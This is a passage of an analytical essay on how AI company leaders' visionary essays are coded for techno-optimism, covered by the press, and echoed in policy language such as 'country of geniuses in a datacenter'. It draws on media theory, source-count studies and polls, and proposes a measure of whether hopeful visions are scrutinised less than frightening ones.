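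Pérez-Urbina reports that the executives moved towards the doctrine and further apart from one another after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text, but only Khosla and Pichai have text in the sample from both before and after the release. Both moved sharply towards the doctrine. Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Suleyman have no text from before the release, and Taneja has none from after it, so their scores can't show a change across that date.

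He supports the finding by noting that four of the five texts with the most "cult of technology" language came after ChatGPT, as did four of the five that played down concerns the most. But ten of the 14 texts came after ChatGPT. Five texts picked at random would include an average of 3.6 from that period, so four is about what chance would produce.

The occasion also matters. Amodei's 2023 text consists of remarks on safety policy for a government summit on AI safety, whereas a year later he set out to write about AI's benefits. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that two such texts may differ even if their author hasn't changed his mind.

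### One essay, two verdicts

Barkett concludes that Altman's and Amodei's essays share the same underlying structure. Pérez-Urbina puts Altman's near the top of his scale but calls Amodei's "benign techno-optimism", meaning optimism whose author argues seriously against his own side and looks for remedies outside technology. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina disagree mostly because they treat concessions differently. When Amodei writes that success will take political effort, Pérez-Urbina counts the sentence against the doctrine, while Barkett thinks such sentences help make the vision convincing.

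Pérez-Urbina shares some of that suspicion, suggesting that benign optimism might help keep the industry in charge of its own oversight. The essays' wording can't settle this, because a sincere concession and a tactical one may use the same words. Pérez-Urbina is more convincing than Barkett on the narrower question of whether the two essays argue alike, because Amodei devotes pages to what could stop his forecast from coming true and Altman only a few sentences.

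He coded the texts himself and reports no second coder, so nobody knows whether another reader would label the sentences the same way. He calls his paper a work against the doctrine by "a concerned techno-optimist". The doctrine is excessive by definition, but a coder can't tell from a sentence whether its optimism is excessive, so a correct prediction of abundance scores the same as a foolish one.

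Some of the coding rules are also hard to defend. An author who refutes a worry earns a point for the doctrine, however good the refutation is. Proposing better tools for inspecting AI models earns two points, the same as dismissing the danger. Length also distorts the comparison between Altman and Amodei, because ten sentences about a wonderful future add 20 points to a 1,000-word essay but only about 1.4 to a 14,000-word one.

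Neither study includes a comparison group, and the same persuasive techniques are easy to find elsewhere. In *Talking AI into Being*, published before ChatGPT was released, Bareis and Katzenbach studied the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and supported this with talk of a grand legacy and international competition. Naming a new age is also popular. The World Economic Forum's *A call for global cooperation in the Intelligent Age* announces an era with almost the same name as Altman's. Schwab Academy's audiobook *Thriving and Leading in the Intelligent Age* (2025) places that era after the Agricultural, Industrial and Digital Ages.

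If ministries and conference organizers also write like this, the special position of a frontier lab can't fully explain it. People with a stake in a technology may just promote it this way. There is some evidence against Barkett's fear that such visions crowd out the alternatives. *The Stories We Govern By* describes a study of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI law, in which different groups put forward distinct and often conflicting visions. But those responses came before the leaders' essays, so they aren't evidence of what the essays have done since.

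Neither study measures whether the moves persuade anyone, as both authors acknowledge. Early reviews of "Machines of Loving Grace" differed. Sherwood News saw through the first move, while EDRM's reviewer considered the essay rigorous, the effect Barkett would predict. A proper test would give some readers the essay with its disclaimers and others a version without them, then ask both groups how much they trusted the forecasts.

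### A manufactured inevitability, or a fair forecast?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan makes the broader accusation that companies, investors and reporters have manufactured the belief that superintelligence is inevitable by repeating it. O'Sullivan teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, and the magazine Noema published his essay in December 2025.

He writes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century, and that the date keeps moving. A forecast of five to 20 years is near enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to postpone accountability. Altman's "few thousand days" falls within that range, but Amodei's "as early as 2026" was close enough for readers to remember and check.

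O'Sullivan also objects to the vocabulary. He argues that people who call "alignment" the central problem assume that superhuman AI will exist and that controlling it is a technical matter rather than a political one. Money and researchers then go toward the predicted AI instead of other kinds. He says the public also neglects people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by software. He would rather see worker-run data trusts, Indigenous control of data, and citizens' assemblies with real power over how cities use AI. He wants people to ask who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming.

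The question is good, but he pushes the answer too far. Barkett finds a bid for authority in the leaders' hopes, and O'Sullivan finds one in their warnings. If hope and fear both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to imagine what a leader could write that would count against it. O'Sullivan also uses the third move himself when he grants that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* organized a confused debate, then accuses Bostrom of making speculation seem respectable. Conceding a point before attacking is a normal way to argue, which is another reason not to treat it as a sign of ideology.

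The simplest reply to O'Sullivan is that the leaders may believe what they write and may be partly right. Amodei argues that AI's development is inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. If one lab stopped, its competitors would carry on. Events have also weakened the argument from broken promises. Eleven months after O'Sullivan's essay, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems.

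Even if AI is coming, that doesn't settle how fast it will develop, who will own it or what rules will govern it. Amodei's own essay contains a counterexample in nuclear power, which he thinks regulations and misplaced fears held back. Nuclear power had "Atoms for Peace" behind it, so even a vision with a government's full support can stall. Amodei also called in 2026 for the labs to slow down, which makes sense only if the pace is a choice.

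If the essays help raise the money that builds the AI they predict, no one will know whether it would have been built without them, so the forecast's success wouldn't settle the argument.

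## Why a company leader's post travels further than other writing

A post can only persuade people who come across it. Altman and Amodei publish on personal websites, which anyone can easily set up, yet reporters write about their posts within hours. This may be because they know more than other people who write about AI, or because their position brings them attention that equally well-informed writers don't get.

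### From a personal blog to everyone's feed

Altman's blog is a plain page on a commercial hosting service, and he publishes there without an editor. A graduate student could set up the same page, but Altman can link to a new post for millions of followers on X, including reporters whose job is to cover OpenAI.

In January 2026, Axios had Amodei's 38-page essay on AI's dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology", before its release. The Axios story introduced him as the architect of "the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and called Anthropic's newest tools the talk of Silicon Valley. Quotations from the essay make up well over half of the story's words, and most of them are in a list of warnings. The writers quoted no outside expert, although an advance copy can give reporters time to call one. They told readers that they had the essay early, but not on what terms.

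Such an arrangement benefits both sides. The outlet has a finished story while its competitors are still reading, and the author gets a first report largely in his own words. The head start matters more for longer essays. At about 240 words a minute, 20,000 words take nearly an hour and a half to read, so a reporter who first sees the essay on Monday morning has a strong reason to work from an existing story.

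Leaders then repeat their arguments in interviews and on podcasts. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, found that AI was becoming a more popular topic on the 100 biggest podcasts, where chief executives could present their positive views. These appearances evidently aren't limited to the heads of frontier labs, since half of the ten executives Sanchis gives as examples lead, or used to lead, companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it, including a sports retailer and a staffing firm.

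Newsletter writers who critique the essays in detail also send a few more people to the originals. Mowshowitz answered "The Gentle Singularity" passage by passage, quoting each one first. His reply also appeared on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Thanks For the Memos*. He answered Amodei's January essay the same way in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Thorough rebuttals like these take hours to write. The reply to Amodei quotes Harlan Stewart, a critic of the AI industry, who had a lot to say about the essay but found it "exhausting to react to this kind of thing".

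Finally, other people write summaries for readers who will never open the essay. Mowshowitz linked to a popular summary on X, called it "slop", and noted that it tried to present Amodei as the reasonable middle between two extremes.

### Why reporters turn to the same people

Media scholars described most of these advantages decades ago. In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), Oscar Gandy introduced the information subsidy, ready-made material that a source gives journalists to make its version of events easier to report. His theory predicts that AI companies will get more coverage, with fewer independent voices in it, when they supply good material to newsrooms that are short of time. The Axios story fits this well. But a 38-page essay takes longer to read than a press release, so most of the subsidy comes from the early copy and the quotable lines. Universities and campaign groups also hand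 out material, and Gandy's theory doesn't explain why reporters would prefer Amodei's, except that his company can afford to produce more of it.

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of how the British press covered mugging, Stuart Hall and four colleagues argued that deadlines and the duty to be impartial push reporters towards people with an official position, such as judges and police chiefs. These "primary definers" explain the problem first, and everyone else has to respond on their terms. If company leaders play this role in AI news, critics will argue about when superintelligence will arrive and how to make it safe, but rarely about whether it deserves so much attention. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about the word "alignment".

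The sociologist Philip Schlesinger later objected that Hall and his colleagues paid too little attention to disagreements among powerful sources. His objection applies strongly here because Zuckerberg, Amodei and Altman define the main danger of AI differently, and in November 2026 they and their colleagues argued in public about who should be in charge.

In "Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States" (1990), W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists "index" the range of opinion in their stories to the range they hear in mainstream government debate. He tested this on *New York Times* coverage of American policy towards Nicaragua, where opposing views faded from the news once Congress stopped voicing them. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that company leaders will be prominent in the news if officials treat them as part of the debate. Congress increasingly treats them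 that way. The industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of neutral academics has fallen sharply, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from Stanford's annual AI Index.

Indexing probably explained less in earlier years. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, describe the AI debate as largely "event-driven", meaning that it starts with events rather than with an election or a parliamentary debate. Journalists have more say in such debates. In the 2020–2022 articles they studied, politicians supplied only 3.2% of the interpretations of AI.

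The oldest and simplest of the four theories comes from "The Structure of Foreign News" (1965). Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and listed twelve features that make an event newsworthy. One is the involvement of elite people, whose actions seem to have larger consequences and who can stand for a big, abstract subject. The theory predicts that a famous executive will make news even with a post that isn't about the future of AI. Altman wrote such a post in the middle of the night in April 2026, after an arson attack on his home, and admitted that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Axios opened its newsletter for communications professionals with that line. The attack was news in itself, but the national press quotes few arson victims' blogs.

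The theory predicts attention, not approval, so 404 Media's headline about Zuckerberg's "deranged" essay fits it as well as any flattering one.

Amodei's rise allows a rough comparison of these theories. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, based on 12,000 articles from 2025, gave him 4% of the coverage of AI leaders, against 33% for Altman and 27% for Musk. In the first half of 2026, Sanchis put him at 17%, with Altman at 28% and Musk at 30%. "Machines of Loving Grace" had been online throughout 2025, so an admired essay had not been enough to make him prominent. Sanchis attributes the change to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls, which fits Bennett's theory. But "The Adolescence of Technology" came out in the same six months, and Anthropic's products were also doing well, so the clashes may not explain the whole increase.

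### Who gets quoted

The best-known count of sources in AI news dates from 2018, when Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarized eight months of reporting by six British outlets. Nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Companies supplied 33% of the sources (Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*) and academics about 17% (Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*).

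Later researchers have used different methods. Zai and colleagues had eleven coders identify each interpretation of AI in an article and who offered it. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, took articles from three American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT and checked which kinds of people each one cited. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, used software to find names in German newspapers and magazines, then sorted the people quoted by hand. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked only at *The New York Times*.

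| Study | Sample | Percentages are shares of | Companies | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Sources | 33% | About 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | Interpretations of AI | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles citing at least one such person | 75% | 64%, including other experts outside companies |
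| Lüders and colleagues | 905 articles, ten German newspapers and magazines, 2022–24 | People quoted on language models | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, 45 markets, January–June 2026 | Leading commentators | 55%, including 30% for chief executives | 14% |

Companies match or exceed academics in every row, but the gap ranges from almost nothing in Germany to about four to one in Sanchis's figures for 2026. The gap varies partly because the teams counted different things. Zai and colleagues included journalists as speakers, and journalists supplied 62.6% of all interpretations. Without journalists, companies would account for 36% of the remaining interpretations and scientists for 31%.

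The counting method matters even more. When Zai and colleagues repeated the count with software, the politicians' share rose from 3% to 33%, because the program included people whose actions an article merely mentioned. Sanchis's figures also require caution. In her summary, chief executives make up almost half of all commentators, but her chart shows 30%. She also counts the heads of all kinds of companies, not just AI labs.

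The German result is the best evidence against the idea that industry dominates the debate. Musk and Altman were the recurring names, but they accounted for only 33 and 32 of the 1,247 appearances that Lüders and colleagues recorded. Barakat's finding supports the idea, though she doesn't report how many articles she examined. She also noticed that *The New York Times* called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

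Articles also tend to be more favorable when the people they cite have a stake in the AI product discussed. Vicsek and colleagues sorted articles by whether they cited such people, who could include university researchers who had helped build the product. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 46% of the 115 that also cited others and 12% of the 41 that cited nobody with a stake.

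These figures don't prove that the sources made the articles favorable. A reporter covering a product launch will probably call the maker and write something positive anyway, and a maker may refuse to talk to a reporter investigating a failure. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. In *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

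All these studies count people from companies in general, and none compares the coverage of a leader's essay with that of a similar essay by somebody else. The subject has also changed a lot since 2021 and 2022, when the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared in the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read, and reporters who did use them tended to be critical.

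### Perhaps they simply know more

One innocent explanation for this reach is that a leader is the best source, and often the only one, for news from inside the company. The head of a frontier lab sees models months before the public does, and knows what they cost and how they failed in testing. Only Amodei or a colleague could have revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

The findings of Lüders and colleagues seem at first to support this explanation. They divided people with expertise on language models into types. The largest group, at 41%, had the practical skill to build such systems, and most of its members worked for AI or software companies. Only 20% studied how the technology works and where it fails, and another 25% spoke about its ethics.

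But the coding can't show that the people quoted knew more, because Lüders and colleagues partly assumed it. They illustrate their coding rules with Sundar Pichai's remark that AI is more profound than electricity or fire. Making that comparison takes no technical knowledge, but they classed Pichai as an expert in developing AI because of his job at Google.

Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to decide which leaders get the most attention. Hassabis runs a leading laboratory and has a Nobel Prize for work with AI, yet Sanchis puts his share of the coverage of leading voices at 3%, a tenth of Musk's. Musk also made news by merging his AI company with SpaceX and through disputes over its chatbot, Grok. Those are reasons to cover him, but they don't show that he understands AI better than Hassabis does. Amodei's share more than quadrupled between 2025 and early 2026, which growth in his knowledge can't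 explain.

Attention is just as uneven among academics. The Reuters Institute examined press mentions of the 150 most cited AI researchers in Britain and the United States and found that the mentions were concentrated on very few people.

A leader's essays also cover topics beyond his inside knowledge. That knowledge helps him judge what next year's models will do, but it helps much less with how fast poor countries will grow or what people will do without jobs, where an economist may know more. Reporters probably consider a leader worth quoting because he is well informed, but fame and power seem to matter more when they decide whom to quote first.

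### Why views are not readers

In April 2026, ten months after "The Gentle Singularity" went online, Ars Technica reported that it had nearly 600,000 readers. That is a large audience for a blog post, but only one reader for every 500 of the 300 million people who were already using ChatGPT each week when Altman wrote "Reflections". Most people who have heard of the essay must have heard of it secondhand.

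The summary of Amodei's January essay that Mowshowitz called "slop" had about 3 million views on X. That is about five times the figure for Altman's blog, but the two figures measure different things. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls straight past, and it can count the same person again later. The blog figure probably comes from a page counter, which records only people who clicked but may count someone twice if they use both a phone and a laptop.

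An invented example shows how quickly views shrink. Suppose each person saw the summary one and a half times on average:

3,000,000 views / 1.5 = 2,000,000 people

2,000,000 × 1/10 who read the summary to the end = 200,000 readers of the summary

200,000 × 1/20 who then read the essay = 10,000 readers of the essay

More generous guesses could make the last number ten times higher without changing the view count of 3 million. Those 200,000 people would have read a stranger's version of Amodei's argument that left out most of his reservations.

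Web browsing records also suggest that in-depth writing about AI has a small audience. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) examined the browsing data of 900 American adults for March 2025, the month after Altman posted "Three Observations". About six in ten had come across an AI-written summary while searching, but they seldom opened pages that discussed AI in any depth.

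### Attention without trust

Polls give little sign that attention has brought these leaders much trust. In 2026 CNBC asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65% said no for each leader, TechSpot reported. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Altman at 31%, Musk at 30% and Zuckerberg at 29%. More than two-thirds distrusted Amodei, according to Common Dreams (2026). Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no "don't know" option, which may have increased distrust of the less familiar leaders.

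The trust ranking has little to do with fame. Musk received ten times as much coverage as Nadella in Sanchis's figures for early 2026, yet slightly fewer young Americans trusted him. Her coverage figures are global and the poll is American, but if attention reliably produced trust, Musk would probably have ranked above Nadella.

Older Americans are wary too. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup asked about all businesses that use AI, not just the labs.

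Opinions of the companies now depend partly on politics. In the Harris Poll of company reputations that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats; two years earlier, the gap was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 most visible brands, so a company can evidently have a good public reputation even when most young adults distrust its leader.

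Outside the United States, too, the people reporters quote most are not the ones the public trusts most. Sanchis also asked 6,300 people in 19 countries whom they trusted when forming an opinion on AI. Academics came first, although they made up only 14% of commentators in the news, and chief executives were among the least trusted. Over the same period, she reports, public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%. She suggests that people increasingly judge AI by using it. If so, the leaders' essays would have less influence than the leaders or their critics suppose.

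People can distrust a leader and still believe what he predicts. When CNBC asked whether these men would act responsibly, someone might have answered no because they accepted that AI will be as powerful as Altman says. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* reported that, in the 2026 AI Index, 69% of experts but only 21% of the American public thought AI would benefit the economy. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%, so the public was most hopeful about the subject Amodei writes about in most detail. But these numbers match a survey for which Pew questioned the public in August 2024, a month before "The Intelligence Age" appeared, so neither Altman's essay nor Amodei's can have produced that hope.

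## How the leaders' phrases enter news and policy language

People who distrust Amodei, or have never heard of him, can still use his phrases. This section follows four of the leaders' phrases: "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "a few thousand days", "gentle singularity" and "personal superintelligence". Only "country of geniuses" can be clearly traced into government records, mostly through Anthropic's own use of it.

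### From an essay to a congressional hearing

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei listed the abilities he expected of powerful AI and added, "We could summarize this as a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'." Windows Central's headline instead used the Nobel Prize comparison from the same definition. *Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a critical response, expands the country into a "continent of PhD-level intelligences". The critic reverses the roles by imagining humans living inside a data center run by less intelligent beings, and asks whether the humans would try to take over the world outside.

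Five months after the essay, Anthropic (2025) used the phrase twice in a ten-page submission to the White House, responding to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company called the phrase "a useful conceptual framework" for powerful AI and cited Amodei's essay in a footnote. Later in the submission, it wrote that technology equivalent to a "country of geniuses inside a datacenter" would "fundamentally transform our economy". It also asked for tighter export controls on chips, government testing of AI models, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027.

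Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, used the phrase before Congress that June. In the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he repeats the submission's sentence almost word for word and doesn't mention Amodei. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, then applied the phrase to weapons, whereas in the essay the geniuses mostly cured diseases. "As my friend Jack mentioned", he said, a "country full of geniuses in a data center" might invent new missiles and missile defenses.

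| Date | Who | Wording | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Amodei's essay |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic | "country of geniuses inside a datacenter" | Quotation marks only |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark | "a country of geniuses in a data center" | None |
| 25 June 2025 | Beall | "a country full of geniuses in a data center" | Clark |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark | "a country of geniuses and a data center" | None |

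None of the committee's members repeated the phrase. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii came closest, crediting Amodei with a different phrase, "token tax", for a tax that would give the government a small share of the revenue from language models. Legislators may find that phrase easier to use because it names something Congress can pass.

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei took his own metaphor literally and asked readers to suppose that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared around 2027. Fortune (2026) led with his warning that such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. It then remarked that he hadn't said which threat from a century ago he meant, misreading a common expression that doesn't refer to a particular earlier threat.

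Amodei was still using the phrase in June 2026. No American official appears to have adopted it, although only a search of the full congressional record could settle that. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, gave a long speech on AI policy that July. His office's text of the speech, in *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (2026), contains none of the four phrases.

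### What the phrase leaves behind

A few sentences after coining the phrase, Amodei warned that "even a new country of geniuses" would hit limits and wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". His definition also specifies millions of fast copies of the AI, which may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

Anthropic's submission lists four properties of powerful AI but does not mention the many copies, their speed or the time they would spend waiting. The metaphor calls powerful AI a country because there would be many copies of it, so an official who read only the submission would see the metaphor without its explanation. The official also would not learn that Amodei expected bottlenecks at first, which is the part of his argument that matters most for how quickly the economy might change.

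The timing also changed. The essay says powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might "take much longer". The submission says it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and the opening page says without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic went further in a summary on its website, which wrongly says that Amodei writes in "Machines of Loving Grace" that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Misreporting its own chief executive made the company's requests sound more urgent.

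The missing limits can be excused, because a submission to officials has to be short and this one pointed to the full essay. But those reasons don't justify changing "could" to "will", which saves no space.

Clark's timing also shifted during the hearing. When he argued for export controls and testing, he said powerful AI was about 18 months away. Tokuda then asked whether companies like his should pay for the infrastructure they rely on. Clark said that if a country of geniuses arrived "in several years", it would be worth looking at the technology "with fresh eyes", and that this was a conversation to be ready for in three or four years. Both timelines could be right, since AI's effects on society might lag behind its arrival. Still, he called for immediate action on the threat from China but treated payment by the companies as a question for later.

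Reporters also dropped Amodei's caveat about timing, though not to lobby. His January 2026 essay reprinted his full definition of powerful AI, including the limits, and repeated that powerful AI might be "considerably further out" than one or two years. But Axios reported that he strongly believed "we will face the stark reality" of it "within a year or two".

### Three phrases that stayed mostly in the press

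Altman's best-known sentence begins, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and adds that it may take longer. Siegler quoted it and predicted that it would get all the attention. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* reported that people on X had already seized on it. Morris used the phrase in a headline the next day. TechRadar put "Superintelligence is coming" directly under its more cautious headline. TechSpot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman predicts superintelligence could arrive* was more suspicious and, like Axios, mentioned OpenAI's fundraising.

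The phrase probably caught on because it uses days, an unusual unit for a span of years. "In roughly five to fourteen years" would have made a less striking headline. Counting in days also moves the deadline whenever somebody repeats the phrase without its date. Two thousand days from Altman's post end in March 2030, but a reader who first sees the phrase in December 2026 and starts counting then would reach May 2032. Altman gave no such countdown in his June 2025 post.

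The phrase "gentle singularity" comes from the title of Altman's essay, which doesn't use the word "gentle" anywhere else. He comes closest to explaining it when he guesses that living through the change "will feel impressive but manageable". The phrase was in a headline by the next day, in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the Gentle Singularity* (2025). Critics then had to repeat it to identify the essay. Mowshowitz called it a "dream" and Pethokoukis put it in quotation marks, but both repeated the word "gentle", the claim they were examining. Altman had dropped the word by July 2026, when he said in a podcast interview that the singularity was already here.

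Zuckerberg's phrase comes from his July 2025 letter, in which he wrote, "Meta's vision is to bring personal superintelligence to everyone." Early coverage didn't always focus on that idea, and Nolan's headline was about open-source models. A year later Zuckerberg built his long essay around it. Pachocki, at OpenAI, listed a "personal AGI" for everyone among his company's aims. He may have borrowed from Meta, but Zuckerberg may have borrowed the idea from OpenAI first, since Altman had promised everyone "a personal AI team" in September 2024.

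No official use of these three phrases is known, but this is weak evidence that officials haven't used them, because it comes from a handful of texts and not from a search of parliamentary records, EU documents and central bank speeches. The June 2025 hearing also took place only two weeks after Altman's post and a month before Zuckerberg's letter.

All four phrases are short enough for a headline and make sense without the paragraph around them. Three of them also use something familiar (a country, a number of days, a personal assistant) to stand for something nobody has seen. Those qualities help to explain why the phrases appear in headlines. Only "country of geniuses" appears in the federal documents described here. It is there because Anthropic put it there, and a duller phrase would have got in the same way.

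### How "superintelligence" became a company goal

The word "superintelligence" is much older than any of these essays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it widely known in 2014 with a book of that title. He used it to mean a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability in practically every field, and he spent most of the book worrying about how people might fail to control one.

Company leaders kept roughly the definition of superintelligence that a philosopher had used in a warning, but they presented it as something to build. VentureBeat's 2024 report quoted OpenAI's definition, "vastly smarter than humans", and described superintelligence as something researchers were already pursuing. By June 2025 Altman was calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", and a month later Zuckerberg wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight".

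AI leaders also began adding adjectives to "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, named his start-up Safe Superintelligence, while Zuckerberg wrote about personal superintelligence and Suleyman about humanist superintelligence. Each adjective responds to a fear about the technology. Zuckerberg described everyone having "a personal superintelligence", whereas Bostrom had worried about a single system that outmatched everybody else. Whether Zuckerberg's picture is more accurate depends on whether he is right that many agents would keep one another in check.

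At the June 2025 hearing, members of Congress used the word "superintelligence" readily. Beall told them that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward artificial superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" and not a race between nations. Ritchie Torres of New York later described "the race for artificial superintelligence" as a strategic arms race between the United States and China, and said the first country to get there would probably be the superpower of the century. Torres may have written his remarks beforehand, so he didn't necessarily hear Beall's distinction and then drop it. Tokuda, on the same committee, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced.

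The word was also reaching legislation. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would define "artificial superintelligence" in law. Part of the definition is that the AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks. That is close to what most writers call AGI, and far below what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. If Congress adopted the definition, a company's AI could meet this part of it well before the company's own scientists would call the AI superintelligent.

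Not everyone uses the word. McCormick's 2026 speech doesn't contain it, though he borrowed other industry terms, such as "frontier labs". He also said he was skeptical of "utopians who promise effortless abundance". Abundance is one of the leaders' favorite words, so someone relying on word counts alone would wrongly conclude that they had persuaded him.

### Claims can travel without the words

A search for the leaders' phrases can miss policy statements that draw on their views in other words. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". She used none of the four phrases. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind her claim. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025),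 the Commission took about three months to answer. It cited its own staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four experts: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

Three of the four people on the list run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs. Bengio doesn't, and his inclusion is hard to reconcile with the Italian headline's claim that the Commission has officially fallen into line with Big Tech. The list also doesn't show that anyone in Brussels had read "Machines of Loving Grace".

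More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The letter had over 200 signatures by mid-November, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Shrishak works for the Irish Council, so they are parties to the dispute. Their best evidence comes from the Commission's AI Continent plan, which officials will still be working from after the speech is forgotten. The plan says that the next frontier models are "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence".

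In Washington, too, officials may have accepted Anthropic's requests, such as the one for power plants, without repeating its phrase about "geniuses". Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's submission. But a company that lobbies has every reason to say so, and many other firms also wanted faster permits for data centers.

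### How to measure adoption

To measure how far a leader's phrase has spread, a researcher first needs a list of its variants. A search for "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's spelling, finds only one of the five uses in the table above. The others have a space in "data center", an "inside", a "full of", or an "and" that was probably a stenographer's mishearing. A search for "a few thousand days" finds too many results, because the phrase also occurs in articles unrelated to AI, which someone has to remove by hand.

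The next step is to date each use and record who made it. Uses by the author's own company show how hard it is promoting the phrase, so they belong in a separate count. The rest fall into two groups. Some speakers quote the phrase, with quotation marks or a name attached. Others use it unmarked, as if it were ordinary English, and this is the better sign that it has entered the language. Critics need a label of their own, because they can do either. Since there is more writing about AI every year, the count also has to allow for volume:

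adoption rate = unmarked uses by outsiders / all texts about AI in the same archive and month

Four of the five uses in the table's two federal documents came from Anthropic, and Beall credited the fifth to Clark. Neither document shows an outsider using the phrases without attribution, although a simple tally would have counted five appearances in government records within four months.

The rate at which a phrase spreads is hard to interpret without a comparison. A good match for "gentle singularity" would be "AI as normal technology", the title of an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, two months before Altman's post. Both phrases are titles that describe gradual change, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't run an AI company. If Altman's phrase spread much faster in the same newspapers, his position would be a likely reason.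 A researcher would need several such pairs to be confident, because one phrase may be catchier than another.

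## Whether hopeful visions are checked less strictly than frightening ones

Amodei has used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to promise cures and, fifteen months later, to warn of a national security threat. If reporters and critics questioned the warning harder than the promise, the good news the public heard about AI would be less well tested than the bad news. The claim that hopeful visions are checked less strictly than frightening ones, the asymmetry claim, is plausible, but it is also plausible that they are checked more strictly.

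### Turning the suspicion into a test

Scrutiny has four parts: testing an author's claims, quoting independent critics, naming the author's interests, and returning later to see what came true. A researcher could give each article about an essay one point for each part, for a score from 0 to 4. Then:

asymmetry = average score for frightening texts − average score for hopeful texts

Suppose five reports on a hopeful essay score 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1, and five reports on a frightening one score 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1. The averages are 0.8 and 1.6, so the asymmetry is 0.8, which supports the claim that people check hopeful visions less strictly. An asymmetry near zero would count against the claim, and a negative one would mean that people check frightening visions less strictly.

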